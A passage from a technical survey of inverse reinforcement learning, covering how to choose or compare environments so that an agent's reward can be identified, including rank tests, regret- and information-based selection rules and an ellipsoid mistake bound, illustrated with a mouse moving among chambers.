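where K is the number of lists and ε is the largest loss that the human lets pass without giving a demonstration. The length of the sequence grows roughly with the square of the number of states. There may be a vast number of policies, but the bound also holds for any selection of lists, so we can use a small and varied one.

Suppose the mouse starts in B of the open row, with γ = 0.9. It has four possible lists, because it can settle in A, settle in C, or move back and forth between B and either neighbour. The spread is 0.45, so the error is at most about 2.7ε. If the floor were so slippery that the differences between the lists shrank to a hundredth of their size, the bound would be a hundred times larger. When the agent has little influence on what happens to it, the learner learns little even with unlimited money and would do better to change the dynamics.

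### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh's restricted experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of environments. They propose choosing the environment that would remove the most volume from the set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour so far, assuming the agent gives the least informative response still possible. If some rewards are more plausible than others from the start, the learner can use probability instead of volume.

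If each chamber's reward lies between 0 and 1, seeing the mouse step right everywhere in the open row rules out all but about 31.7 per cent of the possible reward functions. The learner can choose from three environments. In two of them, it shuts one door. In the third, a random gate leads from A to B or C with equal probability, and the mouse cannot leave the chamber it reaches.

| Next environment | Possible responses, with the share of rewards left | Worst case |
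|---|---|---|
| door between B and C shut | mouse settles in A: 15.0%; in B: 16.7% | 16.7% |
| random gate in A | mouse uses the gate: 25.0%; stays in A: 6.7% | 25.0% |
| door between A and B shut | mouse in B goes to C: 31.7% | 31.7% |

The learner shuts the door between B and C, which rules out almost half of the remaining reward functions whatever the mouse does. The gate might rule out more, but only if the mouse declines to use it. Shutting the door between A and B is useless, because the learner already knows that C is worth at least as much as B.

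The last environment would have removed half of all the possible rewards if the learner had used it first. In general, an experiment with a given result never removes more rewards when the learner performs it later, because earlier experiments may already have removed some of the rewards it contradicts. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity, and it explains why a greedy learner, which looks only one step ahead, does not fall far behind one that plans the whole series.

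To see this, let V be the total volume at the start and OPT_n the volume that the best possible strategy is certain to remove in n experiments. At any point, some environment on the menu must close at least 1/n of the greedy learner's remaining gap to OPT_n, whatever the response. Otherwise every environment would have a response that closed less than 1/n of the gap. By submodularity, any n such responses together would remove at most the sum of what they remove separately, so they could not close it. But the best strategy always reaches OPT_n in n experiments. Each greedy choice therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n, and after

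n ln(V/ε)

choices the gap is at most ε.

If ε is one per cent of V, the greedy learner needs at most 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy. But volume is a misleading measure when there are many states. With 100 states, a learner that knows each reward only to within 95 per cent of its range has already removed 99 per cent of the volume. To be sure of matching a strategy that determines each reward to within a tenth of its range, the learner needs an ε of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of V, which raises the factor to 230. The theorem is a good reason to try the greedy rule, but its bound is little help in predicting how fast a learner will find the reward in a large environment.

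The learner cannot carry out the greedy step exactly either. The 180 possible walls in a 10-by-10 grid allow more than 10⁵⁴ mazes, and for each maze the learner would have to compute volumes in 100 dimensions. Amin and Singh instead sample ten candidate mazes in each round and 1,000 rewards from the consistent set. For each maze, they estimate how much of that set a response would remove by counting the sampled rewards that the response contradicts.

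Amin and Singh tested this on the simulated agents described earlier, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. They measured the error as the largest mistake in any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner had an error of 0.27. The better of two learners that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy learner had reached after 16 mazes. The random learners seemed to stall, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no new information. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best combination of maze and estimation settings they found.

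An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the reward for one of the five lesser squares, so a learner with this error may miss such a square. With an error of 0.27, it can tell these squares from the worthless ones. But part of this success comes from how all the learners chose a single reward function from the consistent set. They used an extension of Ng and Russell's heuristic that penalises large rewards and so favours reward functions in which most squares are worth nothing. This suited the simulations, where 94 of the 100 squares were worth nothing.

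### Looking for the costliest mistake

Shrinking the consistent set treats all ambiguity alike, although some of it hardly matters in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments according to what the ambiguity could cost. Their learner has a belief, which gives a probability to each possible reward function, and updates it after every demonstration. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. As the learner does not know the true reward, it averages the regret over its belief. In each environment T, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, which is simply the best policy for the average reward. It then asks the agent for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the highest expected regret:

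max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)],

where V* is the value of the best policy for R in T, and E is the average over the learner's belief about R.

Suppose the learner thinks the mouse's rewards are equally likely to be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and that the mouse starts in B. In the open row, the mouse goes to C under either reward, so there is no regret. If the door between B and C is shut, the learner must choose between A and B. With γ = 0.9, it loses 10 if it is wrong, so the expected regret is 5. Here the learner shuts that door under both the regret rule and the volume rule.

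The two rules rank experiments differently when the learner is also unsure of something less important, such as whether A is worth 0.9 or 1.1. The random gate would settle this, because it is worth 1 per step to the mouse either way. But a wrong choice at the gate loses only 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, so the expected regret is 0.5. Each experiment would rule out one of two equally likely possibilities, so a rule that only counts possibilities scores them the same. Under the regret rule, shutting the door is clearly better.

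The learner can also use expected regret to decide when to stop. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest expected regret on the menu is zero, the best policy for the average reward is optimal in every environment on the menu. Many reward functions may still be consistent with the agent's behaviour at that point, so stopping there would be too early for a learner that wants to understand the agent or predict its behaviour in environments outside the menu.

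In the lava maze described earlier, the learner found all three goals in three rounds, with two demonstrations in each, because every new layout forced the agent to a goal it had not yet visited. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no path to any goal. In another layout, random choice had still not revealed all three after eight mazes, even though the researchers had excluded mazes that walled the agent in. These were individual runs, so they show how the rule works but not how reliably. On randomly generated environments with 50 states, averaged over five runs, the regret rule did better than random choice throughout.

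For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the rule with adversarial IRL, which produces a single estimate of the reward and no belief. In place of a belief, they estimate a separate reward from the demonstrations in each environment and treat these estimates as equally likely. They also fit a joint reward to all the demonstrations, then choose the next environment as the one where the joint reward leads to the worst results, measured by the separate estimates. These estimates barely amount to a belief, since they come from the same unreliable procedure and may all be wrong in the same way.

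They tested this version on a continuous maze and on simulated robots with varying gravity and body features. Each learner received 50 demonstrations. The first two learners in the table spread theirs over five environments, or ten for the maze. Each learner was scored in ten new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert. The last learner, GAIL, imitates the expert without estimating a reward that it can use in other environments.

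| Learner | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by regret | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| IRL, environments chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying the environment helped, but choosing environments with the regret rule did not help further. Random selection scored slightly higher, by less than the margin of error. In the continuous maze, random variety added almost nothing, while the regret rule added 18 points. The agent there had to collect three targets in any order, but in the original maze the expert always took them in the same order. A learner that saw only this maze inferred a reward for that order. When a wall blocked the first target,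 this reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. The learner that used the regret rule did not make this mistake.

On Swimmer, imitation did better than every method that inferred a reward. The simplest imitation method, which copies the expert's action in each situation, scored 130. The same swimming movements worked in all the altered conditions, so knowing the reward gave the learner no advantage, and estimating it only added errors. Imitation also did best on a fifth task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where the imitation method GAIL scored 75. Every method based on adversarial IRL scored well below zero there, including the one with the regret rule. A good choice of environments cannot make up for a method that fails to infer the reward from the demonstrations it gets. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe adversarial IRL as unstable.

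The regret rule also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine. That may be acceptable if each demonstration takes up an expert's time, but not if demonstrations are easy to collect.

### Choosing by information

A learner can also choose the environment whose result it expects to be most informative, which may not be the one whose result is most uncertain. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the difference for a learner that stays in one environment and chooses which demonstrations to request. An older method asked for the expert's action wherever the learner was least sure of it. But if several actions are equally good, as in a jail cell where no action makes a difference, the learner stays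 unsure however often it asks and learns nothing from the answers.

Villin and colleagues apply the idea to the choice of dynamics for an entropy-regularised agent. They measure how much a small change in the reward would alter the agent's behaviour in an environment. If the agent takes one of two actions with probability p, the information in a single choice is proportional to p(1 − p). A choice the mouse makes 73 per cent of the time therefore carries about 30 times as much information as one it makes 99.3 per cent of the time. The learner adds up what it has learned about each combination of rewards, then picks the environment that would add the most relative to this total. The calculation requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first observes the agent in each environment in turn.

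After the warm-up, the largest loss in any environment on the menu falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The bound on this loss depends on how many independent reward parameters the menu can reveal, but not on how many environments it contains. If a menu has a hundred environments and most are near-copies, the learner soon stops choosing the copies. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the menu, the corresponding bound grows with the number of environments.

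Villin and colleagues tested an information rule that scores each environment by how much it would shrink the volume of the region of plausible rewards. This is the softmax counterpart of Amin and Singh's rule, so the experiments also compare volume with regret. The learner had 100 demonstrations and a menu of ten random environments. The losses below are its largest across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. When some environments on the menu were much more distinctive than others, the loss was 12.6 for the information rule without a warm-up, 16.5 for the regret rule and 19.6 for cycling through the menu. When all the environments were about equally distinctive, the losses were 2.9 for the information rule, 3.3 for the regret rule and 3.2 for cycling. Choosing carefully helped little in that case, and not at all when every environment revealed the same things about the reward.

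So the volume rule performed best, even though the goal was to avoid losses and the regret rule was designed specifically for that. When some environments were much more distinctive than others, the volume rule also had the smallest loss on the menu itself, so the regret rule did not do worse only because the test environments were new. Two of the researchers, Villin and Dimitrakakis, had helped to develop the regret rule, so they probably gave it a fair trial. But the researchers used the kind of agent for which they had designed the volume rule, and they told the learner the agent's λ.

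In the 100 random mazes mentioned earlier, the information rule without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. With the warm-up that the proof requires, the rule needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without a warm-up. The mazes were small, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, where the learner cannot compute everything exactly, to future work.

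*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to choose environments for comparisons instead of demonstrations. A robot shows a person two routes and asks which they prefer. If the map has no grass, no pair of routes can reveal how much the person minds the robot crossing grass, so the learner imagines a map that has some. For each imagined map, it samples several reward functions that fit the earlier answers and works out the best route under each. It then looks for the map and pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative. Nobody has to build these maps, so they require only computing time.

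In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six such questions per task. For carrying a cup across a cluttered table, the inferred reward had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended one, compared with 0.75 when the questions used random routes in random environments and 0.51 when the learner relied on its best guess in one fixed environment. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. For a delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, and 0.78 was significantly higher than both of the others. Participants also found these questions easier to answer than the random ones. But Tung and colleagues had told them which preferences to express, for instance that the robot should not carry the cup over electronics. People who have to work out their own preferences as they answer may be less consistent, and six questions may then be too few.

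## How different must two given environments be?

An economist who studies a firm before and after a crisis does not choose either environment, but the two together may still be enough to identify the firm's reward. Suppose that the agent is entropy-regularised and has the same reward for states and actions in both environments, and that the learner knows λ and the discount factor, dynamics and policy in each. Cao and colleagues proved that the learner can then recover the reward up to a constant if the differences between the environments meet a certain condition, and Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. Almost any two randomly generated environments pass the test, but many realistic pairs fail, and some pass so narrowly that the learner would need an enormous amount of data.

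### A test for two environments

As we saw, any value function v fits the policy observed in a single environment if the reward is

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ by a shaping term. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in two environments only if it is a shaping term in both, with some potential w in the first and w̃ in the second:

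w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Constant potentials can always satisfy this equation, and they only add a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation has no other solutions.

It is hard to see from this definition whether a given pair qualifies. Rolland and colleagues start instead from the fact that the true reward must satisfy the formula for f in both environments. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

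(I − γT_a) v − (I − γ̃T̃_a) ṽ = λ log π̃(a | ·) − λ log π(a | ·) for every action a.

The learner knows everything on the right. On the left are 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. To solve for them, the learner stacks the equations for all the actions. The unknowns are then multiplied by a matrix M with one row of blocks for each action:

[ I − γT_a  I − γ̃T̃_a ].

(The minus sign in front of the second block does not affect the test, so we can drop it.) The rank of M is the number of its columns that are linearly independent. It can never reach 2|S|, because adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − γ) to v and 1/(1 − γ̃) to ṽ without changing either policy. The theorem of Rolland and colleagues is that the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

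rank M = 2|S| − 1.

If M has this rank, the equations determine v up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward. If the rank is lower, there are solutions for v and ṽ whose rewards differ by more than a constant.

The policies appear only on the right-hand side of the equations, so the learner can run the test before observing the agent. For the same reason, Rolland and colleagues can extend the test to agents with smooth bonuses for randomness other than entropy. The test does not cover the strict optimiser, because its choices give only inequalities.

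The equations can also show that the reward changed between the two environments. With 18 states and five actions, there are 90 equations but at most 35 independent unknowns, so the equations will usually have no solution if the two policies come from different rewards. With two actions, there is only one spare equation, so the check is much weaker.

### A second environment that adds too little

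Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and γ = 0.9. Each action moves the agent to the other state with a probability that is the same from both states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving in environment A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of leaving in environment B | 13/180 (about 0.072) | 67/180 (about 0.372) |

The two environments look quite different, since the agent moves less than half as often in B. If an action leaves a state with probability p, the corresponding row of I − 0.9T has 0.1 + 0.9p for that state and −0.9p for the other one. The matrix M is therefore:

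| State and action | v(1) | v(2) | ṽ(1) | ṽ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1, action 1 | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.165 | −0.065 |
| state 2, action 1 | −0.18 | 0.28 | −0.065 | 0.165 |
| state 1, action 2 | 0.82 | −0.72 | 0.435 | −0.335 |
| state 2, action 2 | −0.72 | 0.82 | −0.335 | 0.435 |

The first two columns add up to 0.1 in every row, and so do the last two. This relation always holds, but here there is also a second one. The first column minus the second is (0.46, −0.46, 1.54, −1.54), and the third minus the fourth is exactly half of that, (0.23, −0.23, 0.77, −0.77). With two relations among four columns, the rank is 2, but identification requires 3.

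We can use these numbers to construct two agents that the learner cannot tell apart. The first has a reward of zero for everything, so it chooses both actions equally often. The second gets 0.46 for action 1 and 1.54 for action 2 in state 1, and loses the same amounts in state 2. In A, its values are 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, leaving aside the bonuses for randomness, which are the same in both states. Its two actions in state 1 are then worth

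0.46 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 and 1.54 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 1.

In B, the agent stays longer in each state, which doubles its values to 2 and −2. Its actions in state 1 are worth

0.46 + 1.8 × (1 − 26/180) = 2 and 1.54 + 1.8 × (1 − 134/180) = 2.

State 2 mirrors state 1, so the second agent is also indifferent between its actions in every state of both environments, although it would much rather be in state 1.

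Changing a single number in B is enough to separate the two agents. Suppose action 1 leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 instead of 13/180. The first row of M now has 0.19 and −0.09 in the last two columns. Their difference is 0.28, which is no longer half of 0.46. The other rows are unchanged. The second relation therefore fails, the rank rises to 3, and the learner can identify the reward. With λ = 1, the second agent now takes action 1 in state 1 about 47 per cent of the time, while the first still takes it half the time.

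### How much has to change?

A and B fail because of a numerical coincidence that random environments almost never produce. Rolland and colleagues ran their test 100 times on randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35, or 2 × 18 − 1, every time.

They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square, 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. The agent's reward depended on the square and the direction of the move, with no penalty for moving up and a penalty of 10 for moving left, 20 for moving down and 30 for moving right. The two environments passed the test, and the learner recovered the whole reward, including these penalties, up to a constant.

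A change in how slippery the floor is affects every square, but many real changes are local. Suppose two mazes have the same rooms and the same discount factor, and only some of the doors differ. If a potential has equal values on both sides of every door that differs, an agent that tries such a door ends up at the same potential whether the door is open or shut. The shaping term is then the same in both mazes, and the learner cannot detect it. To rule out all such potentials except constants, the doors that differ must link all the rooms together, so at least |S| − 1 doors must differ. In a grid of 10 by 10 rooms, that means at least 99 of the 180 possible doors.

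This condition matters even for the mouse in three chambers. If the learner has seen the mouse with both doors open and then with the door between B and C shut, the learner can tell whether the mouse likes being in C or arriving there. It cannot tell this for A, because the door between A and B was open both times. Shutting both doors at once would let the learner tell for all three chambers.

A third environment can also help. Rolland and colleagues extend the test to any number of environments by adding a set of columns for each new value function. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1. The mouse example passes the three-environment test if the learner observes the mouse with both doors open, with only the first shut, and with only the second shut.

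### Two discount factors in one environment

The dynamics do not have to differ if the discount factor does. For this case, Rolland and colleagues simplify their test. Suppose that potentials w and w̃ give the same shaping term under discount factors γ and γ̃. Rearranging the equation gives

w − w̃ = T_a (γw − γ̃w̃) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side cannot either. Suppose only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. Then γw − γ̃w̃ is constant, and w − w̃ is too, so w and w̃ are both constant. The learner can therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when stacking the matrices T_a − T_b, for one fixed action a and every other action b, gives a matrix of rank |S| − 1.

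Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether a learner can identify a state-only reward from one environment with one discount factor. For deterministic dynamics, the condition is that all states be linked. The ring of four chambers therefore fails again. The mouse has to alternate between odd-numbered and even-numbered chambers, so the learner cannot tell whether the mouse prefers one kind to the other, whatever the discount factor.

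Environment A passes the test, so a second discount factor would have worked, although environment B did not. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the second agent takes action 1 in state 1 only 38 per cent of the time, while the indifferent agent still takes it half the time.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a random environment with ten states and five actions. They first fitted a reward using only the policy at a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six different points. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards were wrong. When they added the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, all six fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. They also proved that two discount factors are enough in a standard model from control theory, where the state responds linearly to the action and the reward is quadratic.

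Outside a simulation, observing behaviour under different discount factors usually means observing different people. The learner then has to know how patient each person is and assume that patient and impatient people want the same things.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each of them. An exogenous variable, such as the weather or the price of oil, may affect everything else, but neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affect it.

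To see why, add to the agent's reward any amount that depends only on the exogenous variable. For instance, a farmer might lose 5 in every dry month. The expected discounted total of these losses depends on this month's weather and how the weather changes, but not on what the farmer does, so it is the same for every policy and the farmer's behaviour stays the same. A different climate can change the total, but it is still the same for every policy. If the variable has K possible values, the learner therefore cannot determine K − 1 numbers, in addition to the usual constant.

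We can still infer from behaviour how much more the farmer values irrigation in a dry month, because that part of the reward depends on an action, but we cannot infer how much the farmer minds the drought itself. We don't need to know that to predict what the farmer will do, but we do need it to judge how much a change in climate would hurt the farmer. Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter avoids the problem only because it is allowed to let the agent influence any part of the state.

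Rolland and colleagues tested this on two examples. In the first, they added a wind with four possible directions to the 100-square grid, which gives 400 states. The wind pushes the agent one square further at each step, and each environment has its own mix of wind directions. The ambiguity shrank as they added environments up to the fourth, then stayed the same. They conjecture that the number of useful environments depends on how many values the exogenous variable can take.

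The second example is the investing firm described earlier, whose productivity is exogenous. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which again gives 400 states. The two environments differ only in the size of the productivity shocks. Identification requires a rank of 2 × 400 − 1 = 799, but the actual rank was 552.

The exogenous variable explains only 19 of the 247 missing dimensions, one for each level of productivity beyond the first. Another 19 are missing because the firm's capital depends on its investment in exactly the same way in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital gives the same shaping term in both. Most of the shortfall therefore has other causes, and a learner should not assume that an exogenous variable is the only problem with a pair of environments.

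### Restricting the reward to known features

Knowing that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features can make up for missing variation between the environments, as it can in a single environment. A change to the reward then stays hidden only if it is both a weighted sum of the features and a shaping term in every environment. Rolland and colleagues add the features to their matrix as d extra columns. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, the learner can identify the reward if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d. It then recovers even the constant, because a reward with a constant added would no longer be a weighted sum of the features.

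For the firm, they used three features: its output, the capital it has left after depreciation, and its investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1, since the firm gains from output and remaining capital and pays for investment. The rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the same two environments that had left 247 dimensions undetermined now determined the reward completely.

This result depends on having the right list of features. If the real firm also pays a cost for changing its investment plans, a learner with these three features will attribute that cost to something else. A wrong list will usually fit the firm's behaviour badly, because 400 states and 20 investment levels give 16,000 equations for 803 unknowns. But the learner cannot detect some omissions this way. If the firm's owners also enjoy high productivity for its own sake, their behaviour will still fit the three features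 perfectly.

### When the learner has only estimates

In practice, the learner estimates the dynamics and policies from data, which can make the rank test misleading. The rank of M is too low only if certain numbers match exactly, and almost any estimation error breaks the match. If a learner estimated the leaving probabilities in environment B, its matrix would almost certainly have rank 3, even though the true rank is 2.

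Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a measure of how close M is to failing. The singular values of a matrix show how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The smallest singular value of M is always zero, because of the constant. The second smallest, σ, is zero if the test fails and small if the environments only just pass. Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in the spectral norm, the most that the difference can stretch a vector of length one). The true environments are then certain to pass if the σ of the estimated matrix satisfies

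σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ, γ̃),

where |A| is the number of actions.

Errors in the estimated policies also distort the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues warn that the reward is stable only if the ratio between the largest singular value and σ is not too large. Environment B with a leaving probability of 0.1 in state 1 under action 1 passes the rank test, but it is still sensitive to small errors. Suppose the agent is indifferent to everything, and the learner estimates one of its choice probabilities in state 1 of B as 0.51 instead of 0.50. If everything else is exact and the learner solves the equations by least squares, as Rolland and colleagues do, it will conclude that action 2 is worth almost 1 more in state 2 than in state 1, although the true difference is zero. An error of 0.01 is typical after 2,500 observed choices in that state. If the leaving probability were 0.5 instead of 0.1,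 the same error would produce a difference of only 0.08.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the learner infers the opposite of the true reward. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the second of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, one action in one state has a very small effect. The pair passes the rank test however small this effect is. But the agent chooses its actions almost uniformly at random in both environments, so the opposite reward, which penalises the second state, explains a finite set of observations almost equally well. The mistake becomes obvious in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave the second state. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with the true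 reward leaves about 34 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite reward about 64 per cent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the difference between two environments by angles instead of a yes-or-no test. The reward changes that are invisible in one environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. A second environment has its own subspace, and the two always share the line of constant rewards. The principal angles between the subspaces measure how far they diverge in the remaining directions. If the smallest of these angles is zero, the environments fail the rank test, and if it is small but not zero, some non-constant change to the reward is nearly invisible in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when this angle is large enough relative to the error in the fit, the recovered reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour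 under any dynamics.

The table compares these measures for three versions of environment B, each paired with environment A. The versions differ only in the probability that action 1 leaves state 1. The fourth column shows how often the second agent, which prefers state 1, takes action 1 there. The indifferent agent takes it half the time in all three versions. The last column shows the largest error in the leaving probabilities at which the learner can still be certain that the environments pass.

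| Leaving probability in B | Rank of M | Angle | Second agent takes action 1 | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13/180 | 2 | 0° | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.1° | 47% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26.6° | 19% | 4.6 percentage points |

The second and third versions have the same rank, but the learner needs far more data for the second. Rolland and colleagues also bound the error of transition matrices estimated from samples. By their bound, about 1,200 observed transitions per action in each environment are enough to certify the third version with 95 per cent confidence in each environment's estimates. The second version needs about 42,000. The bound is conservative, so fewer may be enough in practice, but the ratio between the two figures shows roughly how much more data the learner needs when the angle is small.

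### Using structure instead of a second environment

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to identify rewards from a single environment by using what they know about the reward. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) returns to the entropy-regularised agent with a deadline and a reward that does not change over time. For this agent, each remaining number of steps acts like another environment. The paper puts the reward and one value function for each step into a single system of linear equations. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when adding a constant is the only way to change the reward and still satisfy every equation.

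The advantage of Shehab and colleagues' test over earlier work is speed. Cao and colleagues' condition for this setting compares sequences of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the time available. A grid of 25 squares with four actions and 15 steps has about 268 million sequences, while Shehab and colleagues' matrix has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns. Their test showed that the reward can be identified on this grid from any starting square, even though the agent sometimes slips. When they removed every chance to stay in place, the reward could no longer be identified. This matches Kim and colleagues' rule about loops, since an agent that always moves on a grid can return to a square only after an even number of steps.

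A learner with known features can use the same method by considering only reward changes that the features can produce. If it does not know the features, or if the reward changes over time, it needs a different kind of assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two such assumptions. The first is that the reward switches rarely, as when an animal explores for a while, then looks for water, then goes home, with a constant reward in each phase. The second is that the reward at every moment is a mixture of the same few features, which the learner does not know in advance.

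When the reward switches rarely, they search for the reward with the fewest switches that explains the policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each phase for as long as some constant reward fits it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in reasonable computing time. When the features are unknown, they arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column for each moment and look for a matrix of low rank. Finding the lowest rank is too hard in general, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, a common substitute.

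These assumptions favour the simplest explanation, which may be wrong. If an animal grows thirsty gradually, an algorithm that minimises switches will still divide the animal's behaviour into phases. The reward within a short phase can also be ambiguous, even if the algorithm has found the right switching times. The features are ambiguous too, because different sets can produce the same rewards. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which would be impossible when studying a real agent.

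The method also requires a great deal of data. In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, the agent's reward switched five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches. Given estimates, it found the following:

| Observed trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

Shehab and colleagues allow for estimation error by accepting any reward that fits some policy close to the estimated one. With little data, many policies are close enough, so a reward with fewer switches fits. The algorithm can therefore miss switches, but it does not add extra ones.

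Very few learners could collect eight million trajectories, though Google Maps is an exception. According to Rawat and Rust, its researchers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, in what may be the largest published application of IRL. But those trips came from many people, and combining them requires assuming that the travellers' preferences have enough in common.

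## Can a learner act well in new tasks without identifying the reward?

One mouse has rewards (1, 0, 2) for chambers A, B and C, and another has (1.5, 0, 2). A suitable gamble would reveal that their preferences differ. But if the experimenter only opens and shuts doors, both mice behave the same way in every layout when γ = 0.9. They go to C if they can reach it, and otherwise they prefer A to B. A learner that plans routes for either mouse in these layouts can use either reward function. Fifteen per cent of all reward functions with values between 0 and 1 would work equally well.

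How much a learner needs to know about the reward therefore depends on which tasks it will face and whether it knows them in advance.

### Counting mistakes

Amin and colleagues also studied a learner that acts on a person's behalf without knowing anything in advance about the tasks it will face. "Nature", which may be an adversary, sets the tasks. Each task has its own dynamics and its own known reward R, which the person again adds to a fixed reward θ. The learner proposes a policy, and the person compares it with the best policy for θ + R. If the proposal falls short by at most ε per step, the person accepts it and the learner gets no other information. A larger shortfall counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates the best policy, which shows the learner the discounted share of time to spend in each state.

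The learner aims to limit its total number of mistakes, however long the sequence of tasks. If nature sets the same task every time, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it can copy the demonstration from then on. It then acts well without ever identifying the reward. It may make another mistake on an unfamiliar task, but the demonstration that follows rules out some of the rewards that were still possible.

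This requires the person to notice every seriously flawed policy, which is a lot to expect. Amin and colleagues reply that a flaw the person overlooks arguably should not count as a mistake. That seems right for a passenger's comfort, but not for harm that appears later, such as brake wear caused by a driving style.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner fixes the reward of one reference state at zero. This leaves d = |S| − 1 unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, so the possible rewards fill a cube in d dimensions. The learner encloses this cube in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre c serves as its current estimate. It then repeats these steps:

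1. In each new task, propose the policy that would be best if the person's reward were c.
2. If the person accepts, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
3. If the person objects, compare the demonstrated shares of time, x\*, with the shares x under the rejected policy. Discard every reward θ′ for which (θ′ − c)·(x\* − x) is negative.
4. Enclose what remains in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and use its centre as the new estimate.

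The learner never discards the true reward. After a mistake we know that (θ + R)·(x\* − x) > ε, because the rejected policy fell short by more than ε. We also know that (c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner chose the best policy for c + R. Subtracting one from the other gives

(θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on the side that the learner keeps. The cut passes through the old estimate, which is the centre of the ellipsoid, so it removes half of the ellipsoid. The new ellipsoid extends slightly beyond the remaining half, but its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times that of the old one.

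This shrinking has to stop, because rewards very close to the true one survive every cut. If θ′ is within ε/2 of θ in every state, replacing θ with θ′ changes the left-hand side by at most ε, so it stays positive. The volume can therefore never fall below that of a small ball of radius ε/4. (The radius is ε/4 because the true reward may lie in a corner of the cube.) The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and comparing the two volumes shows that the learner makes at most

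2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which Amin and colleagues write as O(d² log(d/ε)).

Suppose the learner plans routes for a mouse that always starts in B. The rewards are (0.5, 0, 1), and the learner takes B as the reference state. The ellipsoid is then an ellipse, which starts as a circle centred on (0, 0).

| Task | Estimate for A and C | Learner proposes | Mouse prefers | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
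| both doors open | 0 and 0 | A (a tie) | C | 0.5 |
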